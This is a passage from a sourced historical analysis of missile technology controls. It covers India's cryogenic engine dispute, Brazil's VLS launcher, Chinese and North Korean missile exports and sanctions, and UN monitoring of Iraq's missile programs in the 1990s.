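Speier thought this a mistake. His *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (1997) lists what a member gains: a veto over the regime's decisions, access to its shared information, easier imports, and protection from American sanctions on any export that its own government approves. The MTCR has no procedure for expelling a member. By 1997 Israeli officials were accusing Russia of helping Iran make a missile with a range of about 2,000 km. The bargain did stop the sale of production technology to India, at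 least formally, but it only weakly restrained Russia's other exports.

### What reached India

Udupi Ramachandra Rao, ISRO's chairman, argued that India had paid too much for two engines without the technology, and asked for six more. According to Swarajya's *Chandrayaan-3*, India got four flight-ready engines and two mock-ups, with an option to buy three more for $9 million. ISRO exercised the option, so seven flight stages eventually arrived.

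The revised terms fit Washington's stated aim better than the motive many Indians suspected then, and some still suspect, which was to keep a competitor out of the launch business. The United States tried to stop India from learning how to make the engines but let it have seven finished stages, enough to begin launching. That would have been an odd concession if the main aim had been to keep India out of the market.

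How well that worked depends on whether Russia had already completed 60 to 80 percent of the technology transfer, a much-repeated claim that comes from Speier's testimony. Transfers should have stopped in July 1993, but according to press reports they continued for another six weeks, until every part of the agreement was in place. Speier told the senators that he was relying on public reports and could not guarantee them. Lynn Davis, who had led the American negotiators, denied in July 1993 that Russia had transferred significant technology, though some of her colleagues said privately that it had.

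Speier also did not explain what the percentage measured. If it referred to drawings and documents, it would fit what happened next. In July 1993 Rao told The Hindu that a GSLV with an Indian engine could fly in about four years, which suggests that he thought ISRO already had much of what it needed. His engineers were privately estimating ten years. The Indian engine closely followed the Russian design, so ISRO did acquire a good deal of knowledge, whether from documents or from the hardware that Russia delivered openly. The later trouble was mostly in manufacturing, which is hard to learn from drawings.

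### India's own engine

ISRO started its own cryogenic project in April 1994. The Russian design was hard to copy. It burns a little of the fuel first, uses the hot gas to spin a pump, and then feeds that gas into the main chamber to burn completely. The pump has to push 18 kg of propellant a second with gas at over 500 °C at one end and liquid hydrogen at the other. ISRO also took a long time to master vacuum brazing, the method needed to join the main chamber's metal parts.

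Engineers first fired an Indian engine on the ground in February 2000 and badly damaged one in testing. By December 2003, three engines had run for more than an hour and a half in total. The first flight, on 15 April 2010, failed when a hydrogen pump shut down about a second after it started. On 5 January 2014, the engine burned for 720 seconds and put a satellite of nearly two tonnes into its intended transfer orbit.

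The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* (2014) argued that this should have happened two decades earlier. That is too generous to the original plan. ISRO's own forecasts allow a rough division of the delay:

- With Russian help, six years from the contract would have meant an Indian-built stage in 1997.
- Working alone from April 1994, the 15-year forecast pointed to 2009.
- The stage first flew successfully in January 2014.

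On these figures, the denial delayed India by about twelve years, including three that ISRO lost on a contract that collapsed. Another five years of delay came from technical overruns. Even twelve is probably too high, because the six-year forecast came from an agency that wanted to import, and India would still have had to learn vacuum brazing from Russian instructors. ISRO had also set aside its own engine project to wait for the Soviet one. Had it acted on its 1983 report at once, it would have had an engine by 1998 on the same 15-year forecast, with or without the embargo.

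India's ability to launch satellites suffered less than its ability to make engines. ISRO had planned to fly the GSLV in 1995–96 but first flew it in April 2001, with a Russian stage. The Russian engine had never flown before, and the stage was heavier and less efficient than Glavkosmos had promised. The rocket lifted 1.5 tonnes instead of the planned 2.5. By Frontline's count, only two of the six flights that used Russian stages succeeded, and the Russian hardware caused two of the four failures. India would have had some of these problems whatever the United States did.

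### The Agni missile continued

While Russia and the United States argued about the engines, India was already testing the Agni, the missile that had made Washington suspicious. Its planned range was 2,500 km. In March 1997 the Indian prime minister, H. D. Deve Gowda, said the program was still alive, despite an earlier government report that it had ended. By 2012 the latest version had a range of about 5,000 km, according to Karp (2012), in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*.

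Bowen believes that India's missile program would have been much further along by 1997 without the wider embargo on parts and materials, and Spector lists the slowing of India's long-range rockets in the 1990s among the MTCR's successes. Both are describing the effect of that embargo, not of the engine dispute. The Agni had no use for a hydrogen engine, and India had already learned to join rocket stages when it built its first satellite launcher. The cancelled transfer therefore seems to have delayed communications satellites considerably but the missile hardly at all. The main gain for U.S. missile control was that the dispute prompted Russia, the seller, to commit in writing to the guidelines.

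### Brazil's satellite launcher

Brazil's launcher was closer to a weapon. In 1979 the military government began a space program to build a set of satellites, a rocket called the VLS (Portuguese for "satellite launch vehicle") and a launch site at Alcântara, near the equator. The VLS was meant to put 200 kg into low orbit using four solid-fuel stages. Its technology came from the Sonda research rockets, which Brazil had developed with American help from the 1960s.

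*Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen, 1996) lists the reasons for suspicion. The armed forces ran the space program, and in the mid-1980s two Brazilian firms, Orbita and Avibras, began designing ballistic missiles from Sonda technology. One was meant to carry a tonne 300 km, and others were meant to fly up to 1,000 km. Avibras sold artillery rockets to Iraq, and Brazilian engineers reportedly helped Iraq extend the range of its Scuds. Brazil also had a secret program that could have led to a nuclear weapon.

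In 1989 Arianespace, the European launch company, offered Brazil liquid-fuel Viking engines and the ability to make them, to help win a contract to launch two Brazilian satellites. Washington persuaded the French government to refuse approval. But in 1990 the State Department let seven Brazilian rocket casings return to Brazil after heat treatment in the United States, over the Pentagon's objection that this broke the MTCR. The department argued that keeping them would weaken President Fernando Collor, who favoured nonproliferation. It then revoked permission for any further treatment.

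The Pentagon responded by commissioning a study from the RAND Corporation, which used Brazil as its example. The study concluded that a new launcher would never earn back its development costs, and that a government facing those losses would be tempted to sell the technology. American diplomats used this argument to persuade Taiwan and South Korea to suspend their own launcher programs.

By the early 1990s the embargo had brought the VLS to what Bowen calls a "virtual stand-still". A Pentagon study in 1992 identified the main gap as navigation and control. Brazilian newspapers and a Spanish news agency reported in 1995 that Brazil had obtained guidance technology on the black market from Western Europe, Russia and the United States. Bowen was sceptical, since Brazil still could not complete the VLS's guidance system a year later. The purchases may also have been real but did not help, as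 with the guidance equipment for Condor II, because a country that buys a smuggled gyroscope still has to write the software, test the whole system and find out why it drifts.

### Membership in exchange for technology

In September 1993 the Clinton administration offered a new bargain to states such as Brazil. A government that gave up its offensive long-range missiles and enforced export controls could join the MTCR, keep its civilian rocket and become eligible for foreign space technology. Earlier American policy had presumed against such exports even to members. The bargain resembled the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states give up weapons and keep civilian reactors. It was risky because a member would keep the same rocket that the embargo was meant to stop. Some critics called the arrangement a "missile supermarket".

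Brazil took the offer. In February 1994 it set up a civilian space agency and announced that it would follow the MTCR guidelines. In October 1995 its Senate passed an export control law. Six days later the MTCR members admitted Brazil on condition that it had ended the Avibras missile projects, though it kept the VLS.

The embargo was one of several reasons Brazil joined the MTCR. Brazil had returned to civilian rule, its relations with Argentina had improved, and Argentina had ended its Condor II missile program, so Brazil had lost much of its military reason for building missiles. It also wanted a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. But the technology also mattered to the government, and officials expected German help with the VLS as soon as Brazil joined. British Aerospace and the French firm Sagem might supply guidance technology.

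Membership brought less than Brazil had hoped. When Secretary of State Warren Christopher visited in early 1996, he pressed the government to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty as well. In 2000 Brazil and the United States signed an agreement to allow launches from Alcântara using American technology, but Washington attached strict conditions and still opposed the VLS. The rocket failed on its first two flights, in 1997 and 1999. In August 2003 a third exploded on the pad, killing 21 people. These failures came after Brazil had joined, so the embargo cannot be their only cause, though the years of delay and the limited help that followed probably contributed.

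### Paying for a substitute

India responded to the denial by developing domestic substitutes, and it succeeded because the government kept paying for twenty years. In 1995–96 the GSLV took almost half of the country's $330 million space budget, according to FlightGlobal. ISRO brought in two Indian companies, Godrej and MTAR Technologies, which built even the first prototypes, and it arranged for Indian suppliers to make the special materials. The denial freed no money for this work, because the revised Russian contract kept the price at 2.35 billion rupees and replaced the know-how with extra stages. Frontline reports that the bill nearly doubled in rupees once the contract was rewritten in dollars and three more stages were added. The government was therefore paying for Russian stages and for an Indian industry to replace them at the same time. China's AI chip makers are now receiving the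 same kind of support.

The skills remained useful when ISRO moved beyond the engine it had set out to copy. For its next engine, the CE-20, ISRO replaced the Russian cycle with a simpler one that wastes some fuel but lets engineers test the parts separately. The CE-20 powers the upper stage of the larger rocket that launched India's Chandrayaan-3 Moon mission in 2023. The Wire calls the American denial a blessing in disguise for Indian self-reliance, but that is easier to say in hindsight, and it leaves out the satellites that India paid others to launch while it waited. Russian hardware also shortened the wait. The Wire estimates that without it the larger rocket might not have appeared before 2020. India has also remained only partly self-reliant. In March 2026 ISRO was planning to buy more powerful engines abroad, possibly from Russia, as The Week reported in *Russia may possibly fuel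 ISRO's semi-cryogenic rocket engines* (2026).

Brazil is also a large country, so size alone does not explain the difference. India was already producing a French-derived liquid engine when the dispute began, and its own communications satellites would need the rocket every few years. Brazil's launcher was short of investment as well as guidance technology, and its 200 kg payload offered no comparable saving. Brazil's government could also get much of what it wanted from abroad by giving up missiles it no longer needed. India, with nuclear-armed China and a hostile Pakistan on its borders, would not give up its Agni missile.

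The MTCR admitted India in 2016 without asking it to give up its missiles. By then ISRO had been flying its own cryogenic engine for two years, so access to foreign engines mattered less than it would have in 1993. Even that access was limited, because the United States kept its presumption of denial for satellite exports to MTCR members (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

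## Missile sales by China and North Korea

Russia gave up most of its rocket deal with India because the United States offered it something better. The same approach worked on China to some extent, because Chinese companies earned money by launching American satellites. It hardly worked on North Korea, which had almost no trade with the United States to lose. Neither China nor North Korea belonged to the MTCR. Both sold ballistic missiles in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but later sold far fewer complete missiles.

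### Chinese missiles for Saudi Arabia

In early 1988 US intelligence found Chinese DF-3 missiles in Saudi Arabia. China had designed the DF-3, which has a range of about 2,700 km, to carry a nuclear warhead. Saudi Arabia had secretly ordered the missiles in 1987, and the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* puts the order at about 36 missiles for $3 billion to $3.5 billion. Both governments assured Washington that China had modified the missiles for a large conventional warhead.

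The Saudis turned to China for missiles after American refusals. Congress would not lift a limit of 60 on the F-15 fighters they could buy, and according to Pollack's *Ballistic Trajectory*, a study of the missile market, Washington also refused to sell them the short-range Lance missile. Iran was firing missiles at Iraqi cities, and the Saudis feared similar attacks. Khaled bin Sultan, who commanded the Saudi missile force, later wrote that the kingdom wanted a seller who would deliver "at speed and without constraining conditions". China wanted the money and probably also hoped for political influence, since Saudi Arabia was one of the few states that still recognised the government in Taiwan.

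Washington could do little except protest. China had not promised to follow the MTCR, and Congress did not pass the missile sanctions law until November 1990. For years after the sale, China objected that the controls restricted missiles, which it exported, but not fighter planes, which the United States and its allies exported. In November 1995 a Chinese vice foreign minister called this "clearly a double standard". The Saudi case gives the complaint some force, because a limit on aircraft sales had helped to create a customer for missiles.

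### How far the M-11 could fly

During the 1980s China also developed two smaller missiles for export, the M-9 and the M-11. The M-9's 600 km range clearly exceeded the MTCR's limit. Syria is believed to have paid a deposit for M-9s in 1988, but in December 1989 China assured President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser that it planned no such sale, and no public evidence shows that any arrived. China seems to have helped Syria in other ways. In early 1992 American officials cited intelligence that China had recently delivered about 30 tons of chemicals to Syria for making solid missile fuel.

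The M-11 was harder to classify. Its stated range was about 280 km, just under the 300 km limit, and China's leaders maintained that the regime did not cover it. But a missile's motor supplies a fixed amount of energy, so a missile with a lighter warhead reaches a higher speed and lands farther away. Over short distances, range grows roughly with the square of the missile's speed when its motor burns out. Increasing the range from 280 km to 300 km therefore takes only about 3.5 percent more speed. American officials argued that the M-11 could gain this speed with a lighter warhead that still weighed more than 500 kg.

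Under a test called "inherent capability", a missile exceeds the limit if it has enough energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever range and payload the seller has advertised or demonstrated. Otherwise a manufacturer could escape the limit by test-flying the missile with a heavier warhead, which shortens its range, and leaving the buyer to fit a lighter one.

### Sanctions and pledges

Pakistan had signed a contract for M-11s in 1988, and by April 1991 US intelligence had seen M-11 launch vehicles there. In June the United States sanctioned the Chinese companies CPMIEC, which marketed China's missiles, and China Great Wall, which launched satellites for foreign customers. The sanctions blocked exports to China of high-speed computers, missile technology and American satellites due to launch on Chinese rockets.

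In November 1991 Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing and, with no Chinese official beside him, announced that China intended to observe the MTCR guidelines. He said this covered the M-9 and M-11 missiles. China's foreign ministry first said only that it "may consider" observing the guidelines. Washington asked for a written commitment, received a private letter from the foreign minister in February 1992, and lifted the sanctions in March. No public Chinese statement had named either missile. Reports had already appeared before the sanctions ended that China had sent M-11 guidance units to Pakistan, and in December 1992 American newspapers reported that analysts had seen about two dozen M-11s there.

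The Clinton administration imposed sanctions again in August 1993, this time on Pakistan's defence ministry and eleven Chinese aerospace organisations. China responded by threatening to abandon its commitment. American companies also objected, because many satellites contained parts on the MTCR's control list and so could no longer go to China for launch. Hughes Aircraft and Martin Marietta lobbied hard for an exemption. Within about a week of the announcement, an assistant secretary of state said the United States was ready to discuss lifting the sanctions.

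In an agreement with the United States on 4 October 1994, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles inherently capable of carrying 500 kg for 300 km, thereby accepting the American test. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) notes that this was stricter than the MTCR, which only presumes that governments will refuse such exports. Secretary of State Warren Christopher called it a "global and verifiable" ban on missiles and their components, according to Scherr (1994), in *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*. But the ban covered only complete missiles, while the United States had imposed both rounds of sanctions over components. Both countries reaffirmed the MTCR guidelines in general terms and left detailed controls on technology for later talks, and Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, wrote at the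 time that "history repeated itself".

Spector counts a third pledge in 1998. In June of that year China also voted for a Security Council resolution asking states to prevent exports to the missile programs of India and Pakistan, which had just tested nuclear weapons. China made its broadest promise on 21 November 2000, when it said it would not help any country, "in any way", to develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It also promised to publish a list of controlled goods. Less than an hour later, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, the State Department said it would again consider applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets, which it had stopped doing in February.

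On the same day, the State Department announced that Chinese organisations had supplied missile programs in Pakistan and Iran. It waived the penalties on the Chinese suppliers but sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian recipients. Its spokesman admitted that the new sanctions would have "very limited economic effect" because the United States had already sanctioned both countries, according to a transcript in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000).

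In early 2001 a Chinese company reportedly sent twelve shipments of missile components to Pakistan. That September the United States sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation and effectively stopped satellite exports again. China published its control list in August 2002, shortly before a presidential summit. It applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the George W. Bush administration blocked its membership. Karp thinks this wasted a chance to bring in a major power.

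Each time before 2001, the United States forgave past sales in return for a promise about future ones. A Chinese exporter could therefore expect to keep the payment for a sale and see the penalty lifted within a year or so. But the promises became more exact. The first was an unpublished letter, the second contained a technical definition, and the last led to a public list that Chinese companies had to follow.

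### Did Pakistan receive complete missiles?

Spector lists China's 1992 decision not to transfer M-11s to Pakistan among the MTCR's successes, but Karp says that China supplied the missiles in 1992 and 1993.

Most of the public evidence supports Karp. In 1995 the Washington Post reported that most US intelligence agencies believed that more than 30 M-11s were in crates at Pakistan's Sargodha air base. The agencies relied on intercepted messages, informants and satellite photographs of the crates, but nobody had photographed a missile outside its crate. Pakistan had reportedly paid $83 million on the contract in late 1992. In June 1998 Gordon Oehler, who had led the CIA's work on proliferation, told senators that China had delivered 34 M-11s in November 1992. In September 1999 the intelligence agencies said publicly that Pakistan had the missiles.

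The State Department said five days later that it had still not determined whether the transfer required sanctions. It cited a "high standard of evidence", but the severe penalty for selling complete missiles under the 1990 law also gave officials a strong incentive not to establish that a sale had occurred. Transfers of Category II components brought only a two-year ban on missile-related goods and contracts. A finding that China had sold complete missiles, a Category I transfer, would have blocked all licences for goods on the US munitions list, including satellites, which Congress had moved onto the list in March 1999. Senate critics accused the administration of deliberately delaying the intelligence findings. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2012) reports that the Clinton administration took eight years to reach a decision.

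The finding of November 2000 was that Chinese organisations had transferred Category I items. Kan takes this to mean complete M-11s, but the State Department's spokesman defined the category as complete missiles, their major subsystems or their production facilities, and did not say which of these Pakistan had received. Complete missiles are still by far the most likely, given what the intelligence agencies had said a year earlier. In that case, China delivered one batch of M-11s to Pakistan and then stopped, rather than refusing to sell them.

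### Factories, parts and private firms

American intelligence reportedly concluded in 1996 that China was giving Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a missile factory near Rawalpindi. Analysts disagreed on whether the factory would make whole copies of the M-11 or only major components. It was almost finished by late 1998, and reports in 2000 described a second factory and Chinese supplies of steel, guidance systems and technical advice. Some of the equipment may have been American, as US intelligence suspected a Chinese trading company of sending Pakistan specialised metal presses and a furnace made in the United States.

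A factory is more useful to a buyer than a shipment of missiles, and harder for a foreign government to take away. By late 2003, Chinese suppliers were helping Pakistan move towards serial production of short-range solid-fuel missiles and develop longer-range ones. Pakistan now needed materials and machines instead of the M-11, and these are easier to disguise as civilian goods.

The sellers had also changed. The eleven organisations that the United States sanctioned in 1993 answered directly to China's State Council, and some of them wanted American satellite business. By 2011 American intelligence described the suppliers of Pakistan's missile program as "primarily" private, although Kan warns that the word "entities" in such reports can include state-owned companies. Private Chinese traders also supplied Iran. American officials usually say that Beijing wants to enforce its export rules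 but cannot police such a large volume of trade. Others doubt this, because the Chinese government has so much control over other matters. Either way, the United States cannot put pressure on a small trading company by threatening its satellite contracts, because it has none.

The United States kept naming suppliers anyway. George W. Bush's administration sanctioned Chinese organisations on 20 occasions over missile and chemical weapons transfers, and Kan counted ten more rounds under President Barack Obama by November 2012. Since 2023 Washington has concentrated again on Pakistan:

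- In October 2023 it designated three companies based in China.
- In April 2024 it designated three more, along with one from Belarus. The Media Line's *US Sanctions 4 International Companies for Aiding Pakistan's Missile Program* names Xi'an Longde Technology Development as one of the Chinese companies.
- In September 2024 it sanctioned a Chinese research institute that it said had worked with Pakistan to obtain equipment for the Shaheen-3 and Ababeel missiles. Arab News' *US imposes sanctions on suppliers to Pakistan's ballistic missile program* (2024) reports that the same round included three Chinese firms, a Chinese national and a Pakistani company.
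- In December 2024 it sanctioned Pakistan's National Development Complex, which works on the long-range missiles themselves.

Most of these targets probably had little property in the United States to freeze and little business with Americans to lose, though a public listing may deter banks and shippers from dealing with them. Pakistan's foreign ministry said earlier rounds of sanctions had rested on "mere doubts and suspicion" (ABC News, *Pakistan denounces US sanctions on its missile program as biased*).

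American sanctions and satellite licences contributed to China's decision to publish a control list. They probably also contributed, to a lesser extent, to its move away from selling complete missiles, although this is uncertain because China stopped at about the time the world market collapsed. They did much less to stop the flow of technology to Pakistan.

### North Korea's Scuds and Nodongs

North Korea entered the missile trade by copying the Soviet Scuds that Egypt had sent it. Its first big opportunity was the Iran-Iraq War. Iraq began firing Scuds at Iranian cities in 1982. Iran, which struggled to keep its American-made aircraft flying, began firing back in 1985 with Soviet missiles obtained through Libya and Syria, then turned to North Korea for more. In the last eight months of the war, each side carried out hundreds of missile strikes.

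North Korea delivered complete missiles to Iran, Egypt, Syria, Libya, Yemen, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan. The Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Milestones* records that Syria received about 24 Scud-Cs, a longer-range version of the Scud, and 20 mobile launchers in 1991 and 1992. North Korea also developed the Nodong, with a range of about 1,000 km, and provided Iran and Pakistan with medium-range missiles and the technology to produce them. Pakistan's Ghauri missile, first tested in April 1998, is based on the Nodong. Pakistan had Chinese help with solid-fuel missiles and North Korean help with liquid-fuel ones, so American pressure on China could affect only the solid-fuel help.

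The United States sanctioned North Korean trading companies for missile sales in 1992, and again in August 2002 over exports to Yemen. These penalties, which Bowen calls "largely symbolic", added little to the comprehensive embargo already in place. They may even have strengthened North Korea's motive to sell. Its official news agency said in June 1998 that the country exported missiles to earn foreign money, and that American economic isolation had left it with few other ways to do so.

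North Korea was open to some bargains, though. The United States held five rounds of missile talks with it between 1996 and 2000, according to NCNK's *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*. In July 2000 the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Il, told Russia's president that he was willing to reach an agreement. The United States had no trade with North Korea to cut off, but it could still have offered money or diplomatic recognition. Clinton left office before the two sides concluded an agreement, so the United States never learned whether North Korea would have kept one.

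Stopping ships did not work well either. In December 2002 the Spanish navy briefly detained the *So San*, a North Korean freighter carrying fifteen Scuds to Yemen. The United States allowed the delivery after Yemen, which it considered a partner, promised that it would be the last, and that promise was more useful than the seizure.

### Why North Korea's sales fell

Pollack reconstructed the trade from the Congressional Research Service's annual data on arms deliveries. Between 1987 and 2009, developing countries received about 1,200 ballistic missiles, more than 40 percent of them from North Korea. But more than 80 percent of the North Korean missiles had arrived by the end of 1993. The data show no deliveries of complete North Korean missiles to the Middle East in the following five years.

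Missile sales collapsed ten years before the Proliferation Security Initiative, the network for intercepting suspect cargoes, began in 2003. Pollack found no meaningful change in deliveries after it started. The Danish ambassador to Washington nevertheless claimed in 2005 that shipments had fallen significantly since the initiative's launch, and the State Department endorsed the claim.

His own explanation is that most of the buyers disappeared. Iran and Pakistan had bought the means of production as well as missiles, and began to make their own. Syria and Egypt moved the same way, buying mainly parts and materials. Seizures of North Korean missile parts peaked between 1996 and 2000, when deliveries of complete missiles were lowest. Other customers had enough missiles. The 1991 Gulf War had also made ballistic missiles look less useful, since Iraq's Scuds did not save it from defeat, while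 American cruise missiles, aircraft and missile defences impressed the Gulf states. If deliveries came two years after orders, the timing of the war fits the drop after 1993.

Pollack's third reason is American pressure on buyers such as the United Arab Emirates, which could get Western aircraft and missile defences instead. The Asan Institute's *North Korea's Missile Supply Relationship with Iran and Syria* likewise attributes part of North Korea's loss of customers to efforts to curtail the trade. Control policy therefore contributed to this loss, mostly through pressure on customers. The MTCR and China's pledges also limited what remained for sale. After 1993 North Korea supplied almost two-thirds of the few complete missiles that developing countries received, and it offered mostly liquid-fuel missiles, which are hard to maintain and operate.

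The data round most deliveries to the nearest ten, and both parties to a missile sale usually try to hide it. The data show much more clearly when sales fell than why. But North Korea seems to have shifted to selling other weapons. Seizures of its tanks, rocket launchers and air-defence equipment rose sharply after 2000, while missile-related seizures declined. If North Korea had merely become better at smuggling, it would presumably have hidden the tanks as well.

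By 2010 Iran and Syria were North Korea's main missile partners, and they worked with it on development as much as they bought from it. According to a study republished by The Republic of Agora (2023), UN experts found missile cooperation with Syria as late as 2019 and with Iran as late as 2020.

Russia then became a customer. Euromaidan Press' *North Korean missile fired by Russia in Ukraine contained US, European components* reports, citing Ukraine's prosecutor general, that Russia fired at least 24 North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine between 30 December 2023 and 7 February 2024. Sales recovered as soon as a large buyer appeared, although the Security Council had banned the trade for more than seventeen years. This is good evidence that weak demand had kept exports low.

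### Foreign parts in North Korean missiles

North Korea cannot build the missiles it sells entirely by itself, but sources disagree about how much help it needs. NTI's *North Korea Missile Overview* calls the program "almost completely indigenous in materials and expertise". *The Scope of Foreign Assistance to North Korea's Missile Program* (Schiller 2019) finds evidence that Russian engineers worked directly on the program, and that outside support may have resumed after a pause in the 2000s. Karp points to the Musudan, a missile that North Korea displayed in October 2010 and apparently derived from a Soviet submarine missile. If Schiller is right, Russia had been helping North Korea's missile program long before it bought North Korean missiles, despite having joined the MTCR in 1995.

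The UN panel of experts that monitored the embargo found that North Korea also bought foreign goods. In 2013 it reported that the eight-axle launch vehicles North Korea paraded in 2012 were most likely Chinese trucks, which North Korea had said it would use to haul timber. The panel identified foreign-made parts in the wreckage of a space rocket North Korea launched in December 2012.

The most detailed evidence comes from a missile that hit Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city, on 2 January 2024. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons in war zones, examined the remains that month. In *Documenting a North Korean missile in Ukraine* (2024), they identified it from several unique features as North Korean, probably a KN-23 or KN-24. North Korea first tested both of these short-range missiles in 2019. The investigators then went back to examine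 the electronics, most of which belonged to the navigation system.

Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) counted more than 290 foreign components of 50 models in the missile. They bore the marks of 26 companies in eight jurisdictions. American companies accounted for 75 percent of the components, European companies for 16 percent and Asian companies for 9 percent. Half of the components had readable date codes, and more than three-quarters of those codes fell between 2021 and 2023. Judging by the newest code, the missile could not have been assembled before March 2023. North Korea therefore took at most ten months to obtain the last parts, finish the missile and deliver it to Russia, which then fired it.

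A company's mark on a chip shows who made it but not who sold it to North Korea. Conflict Armament Research withheld the companies' names while it asked them to trace the sales. The electronics are ordinary commercial products that distributors in many countries resell. Each missile uses fewer than 300 such components, so a buyer needs very little of the worldwide supply. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) describes North Korean sanctions evasion through East Asian markets.

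Later wreckage gave similar results. Andriy Kulchytskyi, who heads a Ukrainian military forensic laboratory, told CNN that all the electronics in the missiles were foreign and that only the metal casing, which corrodes quickly, appeared to be Korean. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine faces wave of attacks with North Korean missiles with Western components* reported a Ukrainian military intelligence estimate that about 70 percent of the parts were American. North Korea depends on Western parts, but Western governments have not managed to exploit this. The embargo may have raised the price of the parts or forced North Korea to use more middlemen, but it did not keep recent components out.

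In July and August 2024, Conflict Armament Research examined four more North Korean missiles in Ukraine, one of which had marks showing that North Korea had made it that year. By then the UN panel of experts no longer existed, because Russia had vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March.

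## Iraq under embargo and inspection, 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War, Iraq faced tighter missile controls than Argentina, India or North Korea ever did. The UN Security Council kept a trade embargo on the country and sent inspectors into its factories with the right to destroy what they found. The inspectors worked there from 1991 to 1998 and again from November 2002 to March 2003. Because the embargo continued during the gap of almost four years, Iraq's missile progress can be compared with and without inspectors.

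Iraq had started from a strong position. The Soviet Union delivered 819 Scud-B missiles to it between 1974 and 1988, according to the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. In 1987 Iraqi engineers reduced the Scud's payload and extended its range to 650 km, enough to reach Tehran. Iraq also had factories left over from Condor II, but it could not build a whole missile itself. When it wanted a stronger engine for a satellite launcher, two foreign governments offered to launch the satellite but would not sell the engine, according to UNMOVIC, the second of the two UN inspection bodies. The general in charge later told inspectors that he had always meant the launcher's second stage to carry a nuclear weapon.

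### The rules of 1991

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq, as a term of the ceasefire, to accept the destruction of all its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km and the plants that made them. The council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry this out. That summer UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of 48 extended-range Scuds, 50 warheads and eight launchers. Iraq hid two more missiles to copy later, then apparently destroyed them in secret by the end of the year.

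Iraq was still allowed to build missiles with a range of up to 150 km. This work kept its engineers employed and much of its machinery running, and it used the same skills as building longer-range missiles. Inspectors therefore had to control missile designs as well as count weapons. In March 1994 UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, forbade Iraq to make any new liquid-fuel missile wider than 600 mm, because a missile with a 150 km range did not have to be that wide. Inspectors also limited propellant mixers to 210 litres, while the mixers Iraq had bought for Condor II held about 1,100.

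### Cameras, tags and visits

UNSCOM's system for monitoring missile work came into full operation in 1994. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), an April progress report, describes it. Iraq had to declare its relevant sites and equipment and update the list every six months. Inspectors made 32 baseline visits to check the declarations and decide how closely to watch each site. They then installed 41 cameras at 15 sites and tagged 182 pieces of equipment and all of Iraq's operational missiles. A resident team in Baghdad made unannounced visits and attended missile tests, and inspectors used helicopters to photograph sites or reach them quickly.

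Inspectors could use cameras on machine tools to see whether workers were making parts for a banned missile, but not to see what buyers were ordering in Moscow, so UNSCOM planned to cover purchases through import monitoring. Governments would notify the UN when their firms sold Iraq a listed dual-use item, and inspectors would track the item until Iraq used it up or scrapped it. UNSCOM rewrote its lists in 1995 so that customs officers would know which goods to report, according to the United Nations (1995). Inside Iraq, inspectors concentrated on techniques the Iraqis had already mastered, while at the border they looked for items Iraq could not make.

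The embargo already banned most of these sales, so UNSCOM had designed import monitoring mainly for use after the Security Council relaxed the embargo. The council approved the mechanism only on 27 March 1996, as MEES's *Security Council Establishes Monitoring System For Dual-Use Exports To Iraq* (1996) reported. The mechanism could track only reported sales, and Iraq's most important purchases bypassed it.

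### The Russian gyroscopes

In April 1995 UNSCOM reported that it had Iraq's full cooperation in running the monitoring system. Eleven days later an intermediary for Iraq flew to Moscow to buy guidance parts from Russian nuclear missiles. Orlov and Potter (1998) reconstructed the deal in *The Mystery of the Sunken Gyros*.

The intermediary was Wi'am Gharbiya, a Palestinian-Jordanian businessman of about 30. He first went to Moscow in September 1993, with money from an account Iraq had opened at a bank in Amman. An Iraqi postgraduate student translated for him and introduced him to people at Moscow State University, one of whom knew an accountant at an institute that dismantled missiles. In November 1994 Gharbiya returned with a delegation of Iraqi missile experts, who signed dozens of preliminary agreements with Russian firms. Officials at Energomash, a large maker of rocket engines, told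 the Iraqis that bribes would work if the government refused approval.

Gharbiya bought about 80 sets of gyroscopes and accelerometers taken from submarine-launched missiles. The institute passed them to a front company, and a shipping agent declared them to customs as "micromotors". The parts went to Amman on ordinary airline flights between June and August 1995. Some of the first batch had reached Baghdad by late July.

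On 8 August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons programs, defected to Jordan. A week later, the missile centre that had ordered the parts threw some or all of those in Baghdad into the Tigris, on its director's orders. On 10 November Jordan, acting on an intelligence tip, seized 120 gyroscopes and 120 accelerometers that were waiting in Amman. In December UNSCOM had Iraqi divers search the river, and they recovered another 33 gyroscopes and 26 accelerometers, which no longer worked. Orlov and Potter calculate that about 180 instruments were still missing, enough for some 30 missiles, though the records describe the goods inconsistently.

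The instruments were therefore of little or no use to Iraq, but UNSCOM had not found them through its cameras and tags. Kamel's defection also led inspectors to a large hidden archive of weapons documents, and the Iraq Survey Group found that the defection halted Iraq's work on long-range missiles until 1998. Another *Note by the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 1995) records that by December 1995 UNSCOM had also learned that Iraq had built and tested its own Scud-type missiles before the war. This contradicted the earlier accounting, which had covered only the missiles the Soviet Union had supplied.

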